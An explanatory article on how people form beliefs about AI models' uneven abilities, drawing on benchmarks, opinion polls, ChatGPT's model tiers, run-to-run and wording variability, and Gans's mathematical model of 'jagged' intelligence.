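# How the Public Forms Beliefs About Uneven AI Capabilities

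## Uneven AI ability and the study of beliefs about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have uneven abilities. A single model can do work that few experts could do and fail at a task that most schoolchildren manage. Users form beliefs about where these models succeed and fail, and those beliefs affect whether users accept an answer, check it or don't ask at all. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how these beliefs form and how accurate they are. Much of the recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of these models now take images as well as text.

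The most striking recent example of AI doing a hard task well comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus stresses the human share of the work,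 pointing out that Alpöge guided the model for months. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when an expert guides it, and most users will get less from it.

Most adults can easily read a clock with hands, but models are still poor at it. ClockBench tests both on 180 clock designs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, put the best model's accuracy at about 50% in March 2026, compared with 90.1% for people. By mid-September, the best model read 66.7% of the clocks correctly and people read 90.7%, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The best model a year earlier had scored 13.3%, and the gap between models and people has since shrunk from 76 percentage points to 24. People who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes, while the models in the Stanford figures were typically off by one to three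 hours.

### Benchmarks, profiles and averages

ClockBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Developers report benchmark results when they release a model, often in a system card, a published document on the model's tests, abilities, limits and risks. Shorter versions are called model cards. A capability profile shows a model's results separately for each of many kinds of task. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, note that the profile depends on how the tasks are divided. A list of mental faculties such as memory and reasoning suits researchers who want to compare models with people, while a list of practical skills such as coding and writing is more useful to someone deciding whether to give a model a particular job.

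An average over the profile hides this information. Suppose one model gets 80% on both algebra and reading clocks, and another gets 100% on algebra and 60% on reading clocks. Their averages are equal, but anyone who needs a clock read should prefer the first. This happens with real scores too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order was reversed on software engineering alone, where Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A programmer who went by the overall score would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

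Averages also hide inconsistency within a single kind of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, seeing a model solve a problem once is weaker evidence than it seems that the model will solve it again.

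Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in trials and the failure looked absurd, so their figures do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The failures they collected clustered in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by the AI company Elorian, gives examples of the same weakness. When shown a photograph of a library shelf with visible gaps, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered, three times out of three, that two more books would not fit.

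### Unevenness and the human pattern

The roboticist Hans Moravec noted as early as 1988 that computers could surpass people at some demanding tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. As Morris and colleagues summarise the point, high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Early large language models were also uneven. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

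The word "jagged" came into use in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment with management consultants. The frontier separates tasks AI can do from tasks it cannot, and it did not match how difficult the tasks looked to people. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised "jagged intelligence", which applied the adjective to the model itself rather than to the boundary between tasks. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, later described two leading models as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of a human mind. Mollick argued that a model could be superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and still need a human expert to find out where it fails.

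In the same passage Mollick concedes that one could call a calculator unreliable at some tasks and superhuman at others. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly but cannot name a colour. This extreme unevenness doesn't surprise people, because they know what a calculator is for and its keys don't let them enter anything else. A chatbot accepts any question and replies to nearly all of them in the same fluent prose, so users get few signs of where its abilities end.

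People's abilities are uneven too. Even the average adult finds long division harder than recognising a face, so Morris and colleagues use the human pattern as the baseline. They count a model as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything. A model is uneven, or jagged, if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern, and they also propose ways to measure this difference. Under this definition, unevenness depends on both the model and the people who judge it. A model can therefore become more uneven while improving at everything, if it improves fastest where it was already ahead.

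The human baseline matters for beliefs about AI because people have a lifetime of practice in judging one another. If a colleague can prove theorems, it is safe to assume that she can tell the time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, observes that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but that this inference fails for AI. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard, easy or similar for people is also hard, easy or similar for AI. The human generalisation function is a broader term for the rule by which people who have seen a model's answer to one question change their beliefs about its answers to others. Projection is one form this rule could take, and experiments can test how far people's judgements follow that assumption.

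### Why training produces uneven profiles

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, demonstrates this on a small scale by writing solutions to the sliding 15 puzzle in a language of 17 symbols and training a small model to continue them. The model receives only example moves, not the rules. Full-size models are then trained further on conversations, code and hard problems. Skill tends to grow where examples are plentiful or where a computer can score the answers, and neither condition depends much on what people find easy. Morris and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that training on problems with checkable answers may make models' ability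 profiles more jagged.

Training data explains only part of the trouble models have with reading clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever time the clock showed, probably because advertisements so often set clocks to that time. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and distorted dials, and when a model confused the two hands, it also got worse at reading their direction. The researchers attributed the difficulty mainly to combining several visual cues at once. Scores have still risen fast since ClockBench appeared, and Illingworth credits the benchmark itself, because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples. If that is correct,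 developers can fix a particular weakness once somebody has measured it, and a user's knowledge of a model's weak spots may be out of date within months.

### Ability, belief, trust and reliance

Suppose a traveller with poor eyesight photographs a station clock and asks a chatbot for the time. The model's ability is how often it reads such photographs correctly, and the traveller's belief is how often they think it does. Trust is the traveller's willingness to depend on the answer when a mistake would matter. Reliance is acting on the answer, such as by walking to the platform without asking anyone else. Everyday talk of "trusting AI" and many surveys conflate these, although each needs its own kind of measurement.

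Researchers measure AI ability with tests, which have faults. A review cited by Stanford HAI estimated that 2% of the questions were invalid in one widely used mathematics benchmark and 42% in another. Some models' training data also included the test questions. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. Morris and colleagues add that a model's benchmark score may not match how well it works for a user, either because the user does not know how to prompt it or because the benchmark does not resemble the user's work. A user who disagrees with a published score may therefore be right about how well the model does his or her own tasks.

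To measure belief, researchers can show people a question and ask for the probability that the model will answer it correctly. Repeating this over many kinds of task gives a perceived profile, which is where the user believes the model succeeds and fails. The range of tasks matters because a user can be right about the model's average accuracy but wrong about its profile, for example by guessing 80% for both equations and clocks when the model gets 95% of equations and 65% of clocks right.

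Experimenters can also pay people for accurate estimates. One common method deducts a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the model turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. If a person believes the chance is q, their expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so people minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, p = q.

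Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this system", and the researchers average the ratings. This method is inexpensive and captures a feeling that probability estimates miss, but a single rating of "the system", like a single benchmark score, hides differences between tasks. Trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability on the task at hand, makes sense only task by task, because no single level of trust can fit all of an uneven model's abilities.

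Experimenters measure reliance on AI through behaviour, and they pay for correct final answers so that following bad advice or ignoring good advice costs participants money. In one common design, people make a first estimate, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. The weight of advice is the change from the first estimate to the final answer, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. Rebholz, Koop and Hütter ran a study of this general kind with advice from ChatGPT, which Rebholz describes in In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*. Participants gave the chatbot's advice more weight than their own first estimate, whereas people in older studies of advice-taking often favoured their own judgement. Verbal explanations raised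 the weight further, but participants discounted advice when the explanation hinted at poor quality.

None of these measures can substitute for another. A nurse may think a chatbot is 95% likely to have a drug dose right and still look it up, because a 5% chance of error is too dangerous. An office worker near a deadline may distrust a summary and send it anyway. People may therefore rely on a model less because they have a low opinion of it, because the stakes are high, or because they can do the job faster alone.

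Judging a weight of 0.6 also requires knowing whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, output that would have been right. The same person can do both with the same model, by believing its wrong clock readings and redoing its correct algebra. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence, is a well-known cause of over-reliance. Algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm err avoid it, even when it outperforms the human alternative. But relying less on a model after a mistake is not always aversion. It is sensible when the mistake is a good guide to how the model will do on the next task, which, for an uneven model, depends on what that task is.

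## Which AI systems people have used, and what they say AI can do

Americans rate AI differently from one task to another. In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with humans at three kinds of question. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning the figures were 33% and 28%, which is close to a tie given the margin of error of about 4 points. On creativity, 25% said AI was better and 37% said it was worse.

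In a more detailed YouGov poll (2026), conducted in the spring, 1,099 adult citizens compared AI with people who do a job professionally. Each respondent rated 15 tasks chosen at random from a list of 22. The table gives the results for eleven of the tasks, in per cent.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47 | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Creating software | 34 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
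| Predicting the weather | 33 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Scientific research | 26 | 17 | 39 | 19 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22 | 21 | 38 | 18 |
| Creating visual art | 22 | 19 | 43 | 17 |
| Customer service | 18 | 20 | 48 | 13 |
| Driving cars | 14 | 16 | 54 | 16 |
| Conducting therapy | 10 | 14 | 55 | 21 |
| Complex ethical decisions | 10 | 12 | 58 | 19 |
| Stand-up comedy | 8 | 13 | 55 | 23 |

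Respondents thought AI's abilities differed widely between tasks, and their answers changed rather little when YouGov asked about a decade from now. The share who thought AI would be better than professionals rose from 22% to 31% for medical diagnosis, from 14% to 22% for driving, and from 34% to 37% for software. For translation it fell from 47% to 45%.

People's answers also depend on whom AI is compared with. In the July poll, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person and 29% said it thinks worse. The split was almost the same for the average college professor, at 30% to 29%. These results are hard to reconcile with one fixed idea of how well AI thinks, unless people rate professors no higher than everyone else. Opinions of the person also affect the answer. While 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden, only 23% said it thinks better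 than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to rate AI above the other party than above their own.

### Ability, trust and expected effects

In YouGov's spring poll, 47% of people trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it not much or not at all. Fewer trusted it to create original ideas (38%), make unbiased decisions (32%) or make ethical decisions (23%). Trust in AI's information varied little by age, ranging from 45% to 53% across age groups. It varied more by education, from 42% among people without a degree to 57% among college graduates.

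Most polls about AI ask whether its effects will be good or bad, so a headline that Americans are sceptical of AI gives little idea of what they think it can do. People can expect bad effects and still trust AI or think it capable. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet roughly half expect AI to have a negative impact on society and only 14% expect a positive one, which makes them the most pessimistic age group. In YouGov's poll, the same age group trusted AI's information at least as much as older people did. Pessimism may even follow from a high opinion of AI's ability. YouGov found that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, which is easier to believe for people who think AI works well.

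Question wording can change survey results a great deal. In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and they split 42% to 41%. Pew asked that year whether they felt concerned or excited, and concern led 50% to 10%. To find out why, the survey newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Among people who spoke only of effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also brought up effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Because the interviews came after the answers, they don't establish Second Raven's conclusion that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. Some people may have mentioned job losses to justify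 a dislike they already had.

### What people picture as AI

YouGov's 22 tasks include translation, driving and weather forecasting. No single product does all of them, so respondents had to decide for themselves which AI system to judge. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) suggests what they might have chosen. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models (6%). Another 3% named search engines. In the full list of answers (Pew Research Center, 2026), almost nobody named driverless cars or AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by operating other software.

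Yet chatbots are only part of what people count as AI in their daily lives. In the same survey, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day. *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the survey, shows that only 16% used chatbots that often (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while about half said they never use a chatbot. At least one adult in ten must therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and may judge AI largely by those summaries.

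People are also often wrong about how chatbots work. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. While 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, only 28% chose the right explanation of how a chatbot does this, which is that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The largest group, 45%, thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better than the public as a whole, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database.

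Someone who thinks of AI as a database should expect it to get facts right but show little creativity, and YouGov's July results fit that pattern. This only suggests a link, because the two surveys questioned different people a year apart. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

Mishra also reports that 51% knew that chatbots can make things up, with 49% of users and 52% of non-users knowing this. However, the question asked about the word "hallucination", and a respondent could have caught a chatbot inventing facts many times without knowing the term.

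### Many systems under one name

Even two people who both picture ChatGPT may have different systems in mind, because the model depends on the user's plan and the part of the app they use. OpenAI offers a free plan, Go, Plus, and Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The following table, drawn from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), shows these arrangements at the end of October 2026.

| Part of ChatGPT | Model |
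|---|---|
| Typed chat, Free and Go plans | GPT-6 Luna |
| Typed chat, Plus, Pro and business plans | GPT-6 Sol |
| "Pro" reasoning option in typed chat | GPT-6 Astra |
| Work (documents, spreadsheets, browsing) and Codex (programming) | Separate models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on paid plans |
| Voice | GPT-Live-1.1 or its mini version |
| Dots (always-on agents) | GPT-6 Astra |

A person's subscription plan doesn't always show which model they have used. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October, it noted that some Plus and Pro subscribers might get Terra as a preset in Work while others got GPT-6.1 Sol.

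Versions also change quickly. NDTV reported that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users in August, and GPT-6 Luna followed in October. Someone who tried the free plan in April and gave up on it had missed three default models by October, though the product's name and text box were the same.

In one test, using a model three months older reduced accuracy far more than using the free plan instead of the paid one. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compared three models on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid one. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and it covers short factual answers,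 not the long tasks for which people buy the expensive plans.

A chatbot may also switch models without the user asking it to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before the chat switched to the smaller GPT-5 mini, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. A user's good first answer and poor eleventh one could therefore come from different models. Free users could also send one message a day to GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI has since dropped the limit on free text chats, but free users must still press a "Think" button to get longer reasoning.

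Voice mode was for a long time the most misleading case. In April 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that an AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one, but ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, whose answers gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. An earlier comparison, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*, reported that even paying subscribers were talking to GPT-4o, and free users to GPT-4o mini, when GPT-5.1 was available in text.

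OpenAI replaced this system in July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026) describes a new voice model that keeps talking while it passes harder questions to a leading text model and waits for the result. Plans still differ. Quartz (2026) reported that free users get a smaller voice model by default and paying users get a larger one. A September release note from OpenAI (2026) added that the text model behind the voice, which could be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, also depends on the plan.

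Other companies build the same models into their own products, often without saying which model or version they use. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at a London university use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside the Edge browser. All had used other assistants, such as ChatGPT or Siri, but not Copilot. The students thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of an ingredient and planned a day trip. Their ideas about other chatbots and web search shaped how they wrote their prompts. Some wrote long prompts to get detailed answers, and others wrote short ones because they believed a chatbot misses details in long ones. They had learned these habits by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from a developer. The sample is too small to show how common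 this is, but the study shows that people can apply beliefs about one system to another they have never tried.

### Who uses what

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend on the question. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a survey of about 2,000 people run with Ipsos, found that half of US adults had used an AI tool in the past week in March 2026. In the spring YouGov poll, 37% said they used AI tools at least weekly. In May the figure in SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) was 65%. Usage may have grown between March and May, but the three organisations also asked different questions and recruited respondents differently. Epoch AI now defines an "AI service" for its respondents as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It cautions in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that even its own changes of wording, such as from "past week" to "past 7 days", may affect comparisons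 between its surveys.

The surveys agree on the ranking of products. In the March survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% Google's Gemini, 11% Copilot, 8% Meta AI, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. In two later Epoch AI surveys, Claude's figure was a little over 4%. Half of adults use chatbots, most commonly to look things up. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten US adults use them to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

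Few people pay for AI, though their number is growing fast. In December 2026, OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying subscribers among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion or so weekly users, or roughly one in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February it had reported more than 50 million, but Faisal points out that this earlier figure left out business plans, so the true growth is smaller than a doubling. The share of US households that pay is lower, at about 3% in February, according to a Bank of America Institute analysis of the bank's customer transactions (New England Public Media, 2026). That figure leaves out subscriptions paid for by an employer or university.

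Even fewer people use the tools behind AI's best results in programming. ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reports that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, fewer than one for every 500 people using ChatGPT. That number had more than tripled in two months and is certainly out of date. Agents are also spreading beyond programmers, though most people who use ChatGPT for free have still never given one a task. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, extended the company's always-on agents to Plus subscribers worldwide and suggested uses such as watching for a lower internet bill.

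The public cannot buy access to some AI systems. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations, and that OpenAI had first offered its Sol model only to selected partners. News about such models can shape what the public believes AI can do long before anyone outside these groups can try them.

### Karpathy's explanation of the gap

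Andrej Karpathy, who popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", connected these differences in a post on X in April 2026. He saw a growing gap in how people understand AI's abilities and gave two reasons for it.

One is which system people have tried and when they tried it. Many people, he argued, tried the free version of ChatGPT some time in the previous year and based their view of AI on it. They laugh at its odd mistakes and share videos of voice mode getting simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. None of this shows what the newest paid agents can do.

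His other reason, which would apply even if everyone paid $200 a month, is that the latest progress has been steepest in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research. During training, a computer can check a program far more easily than it can judge an essay. Programming also earns more from business customers, so companies put more of their staff on it. Someone who mostly asks for advice or help with an email would see less of the improvement, even with the best model. People who both pay for the top agents and use them for technical work have watched them finish jobs that used to take days. Karpathy thinks the two groups talk past each other, though both accurately describe what they have seen.

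The usage figures fit this account well. Few people pay, fewer run programming agents, and the most common use of chatbots is search. OpenAI's error rates support the part of his first reason about the model's age more than the part about the plan, because age made a large difference to factual accuracy and the plan made a small one. This suggests that a free user who upgraded only to ask factual questions would notice little difference, as his second reason implies. His voice example was true in April but has been out of date since July.

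It is harder to establish whether these differences in access cause the differences in belief. Karpathy was describing what he saw in his own feed on X, and he is not a typical user. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of agents. YouGov found in July that people who use AI a lot are more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans on facts, reasoning and creativity. But people who already think highly of AI have more reason to use it, and that alone could produce the pattern. The finding is also about how much people use AI, whereas Karpathy's argument depends on which system they use and for what.

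The same difficulty affects the evidence on paid plans. Among employed people who use AI, Epoch AI found that 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 76% of those whose employer paid. Epoch AI could not tell whether better tools led people to use AI for work or people with demanding work sought better tools. To separate the two, researchers could give a random half of a group of free users a paid plan for some months and ask everyone, before and after, how likely AI is to succeed at a range of tasks. If Karpathy is right, the new subscribers' estimates should rise mostly for technical work, and mostly among those who try it.

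Axios also describes "resisters", who fit neither of Karpathy's two groups, power users and doubters. Resisters understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. Axios doesn't estimate how many there are. They don't refute Karpathy, because they object to what AI will do and his claim is about what people think it can do. But they are a counterexample to the simpler claim that anyone who criticises AI hasn't tried the good models. Access also can't explain every disagreement about ability, since two people using the same model on the same day may still form opposite impressions.

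## Why two users of the same model see different results

Two people using the same version of the same model on the same plan can have very different success rates because they give it different tasks. Suppose a model gets 95% of task A right and 40% of task B. A user whose tasks are 90% A and 10% B can expect a success rate of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. A user whose tasks are 20% A and 80% B can expect 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%. The first may call the model dependable while the second may say it fails about half the time, and both descriptions are accurate for the tasks each user gives it.

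Early impressions differ even more. Over five tries, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.895⁵, or about 43%, for the first user and about 97% for the second. The first user also learns little about task B, because there is a 59% chance that it doesn't come up in those five tries. Even two people with the same mix of tasks can see different results by chance. If both have the first user's mix, there is a 49% chance that exactly one of them sees a failure in five tries.

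### Random variation between runs

A model can also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A chatbot usually picks each word at random, favouring words the model rates as more probable. One different word early on can lead to a different answer.

To measure this variation, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, asked OpenAI models 41 questions from university statistics courses, 100 times each. On easy data-preparation questions, GPT-4o's score did not vary at all. On some harder questions, about drawing charts or fitting predictive models, its answers split almost evenly between full success and failure. Two students who each asked such a question once would get different outcomes about half the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's models vary this much.

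Newer models still vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 191 web research and airline customer service tasks. They switched off the random choice of words where they could. Some variation remained because a computer's rounding errors depend on the order of its calculations, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling.

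The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Scores were low for every model tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A model can succeed often and still score low, since succeeding in four runs out of five gives a score of only 0.36.

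Answers to open-ended questions can vary without any of them being wrong. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked it ten times for the main themes, such as the top five reasons customers wrote in. They then compared every pair of answers, using software to match themes with similar names. On average, 76.5% of the themes in one answer had no match in the other. For two lists of five themes, that leaves little more than one in common. The researchers measured stability, not accuracy, so several different lists may have been reasonable. Even so, two analysts at the same company could get conflicting lists from the same records.

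Benchmark scores vary much less between runs than individual answers do, because each score averages over many questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5% in three identical rounds of more than 500 claims each. Someone who asks five questions sees too few answers to form a similarly stable impression.

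All these calculations assume that a model's chance of success stays the same from day to day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) questions this assumption, even for a fixed version with fixed settings. If the chance changes with the time of day, working at different hours would be another reason users see different results.

### Wording and context

Two people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words, and the difference can affect the results they get. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues, who found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Such figures compare the best and worst formats on models that are now old, so they exaggerate the difference two ordinary users would notice.

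In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from chance. They wrote seven equivalent versions of each question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and had four models answer each version five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it did. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, the small model Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed with each other 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

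In a larger comparison, Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, these made up 55% of the misconception questions, 37% of a general-knowledge test and 20% to 24% of two mathematics tests. Most of the models they tested were small or old. Rabanser and colleagues, who included newer models, also found that rephrasing an instruction could change the result. The latest models generally did somewhat better, but sensitivity to rephrasing still varied considerably between models.

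Two users can get different results because they word the same request differently, and repeating the same prompt won't reveal this. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which models picked and ranked 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. Given two similar wordings, some models produced nearly the same list and others produced almost entirely different lists, even when each wording gave very stable results on its own. Two biologists who worded the request differently could each get the same list every time and conclude that the model was consistent, even though their lists differed from each other.

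Wording also matters more to some users than to others. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its possible wordings. A user who can try up to five wordings has a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer, while a user who needs five differently worded requests to all succeed has an 8% chance. The first will probably find the model capable and the second will find it unreliable.

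Users also supply different context, such as documents, examples and earlier messages. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews experiments in which models were distracted by irrelevant material or used a fact less well when its position changed. A user who pastes in a whole report may therefore get a worse answer than one who pastes in only the relevant page. The right context can help a lot. When Bagal and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 consult a saved list of themes, with each customer record already sorted under them, the share of unmatched themes fell from 76.5% to 10.4%.

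### Errors that users miss

People judge a model by the errors they notice. In the invented example, the second user's tasks fail 49% of the time. If that user catches only one error in five, the model appears to fail 9.8% of the time and succeed 90.2% of the time. The first user, who catches every error, sees an 89.5% success rate, so the second user has a higher opinion of the model despite getting far worse results.

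How many errors people catch depends on the task as well as on their knowledge. A programmer quickly finds out if a program won't run, but someone who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read may never learn what the summary left out. Rephrasing a question until the answer is right works only for people who can recognise a right answer.

### Gans's model of uneven ability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), models mathematically what a user should expect from an AI system with hidden gaps in its knowledge. It places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number, and these numbers drift up and down at random along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant tasks may have very different ones.

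The AI has the exact answer at scattered points along the line. For a task between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers. If the task lies at distance a from one known point and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Over a gap of length X, it averages X/6, so longer gaps bring larger errors, but the user cannot see where the gaps are.

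Gans compares the line to a bridge in which the known points are pylons and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average weighted by distance is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. A walker who will accept an average of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the bridge looks safe by the engineer's average.

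The effect is larger when the known points lie at random. If there are λ of them per unit of length on average, the mean gap is 1/λ. The nearest known point on each side of a random task is also 1/λ away on average, so the gap containing the task averages 2/λ, twice the mean gap. For other arrangements, this ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The bridge has a CV of 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1.36. With equal spacing, the CV is zero and the ratio is 1, so the paradox disappears.

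A user who cannot see the gaps has to choose between using the AI for everything and not using it at all. Gans gives each use of the AI a value of 1 − (squared error)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and gives not using it a value of zero. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. For a random task, the expected squared error is 1/(3λ), so the user should adopt the AI only if q is at least that large.

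With one known point per unit of length, that threshold is one third. Given the same information, someone drafting party invitations, with a q of 1, is right to use the AI, while someone checking drug doses, with a q of 0.1, is right not to. The person checking doses still misses out on the AI's help near its known points, where it is accurate enough, so telling users where a model is reliable can be valuable.

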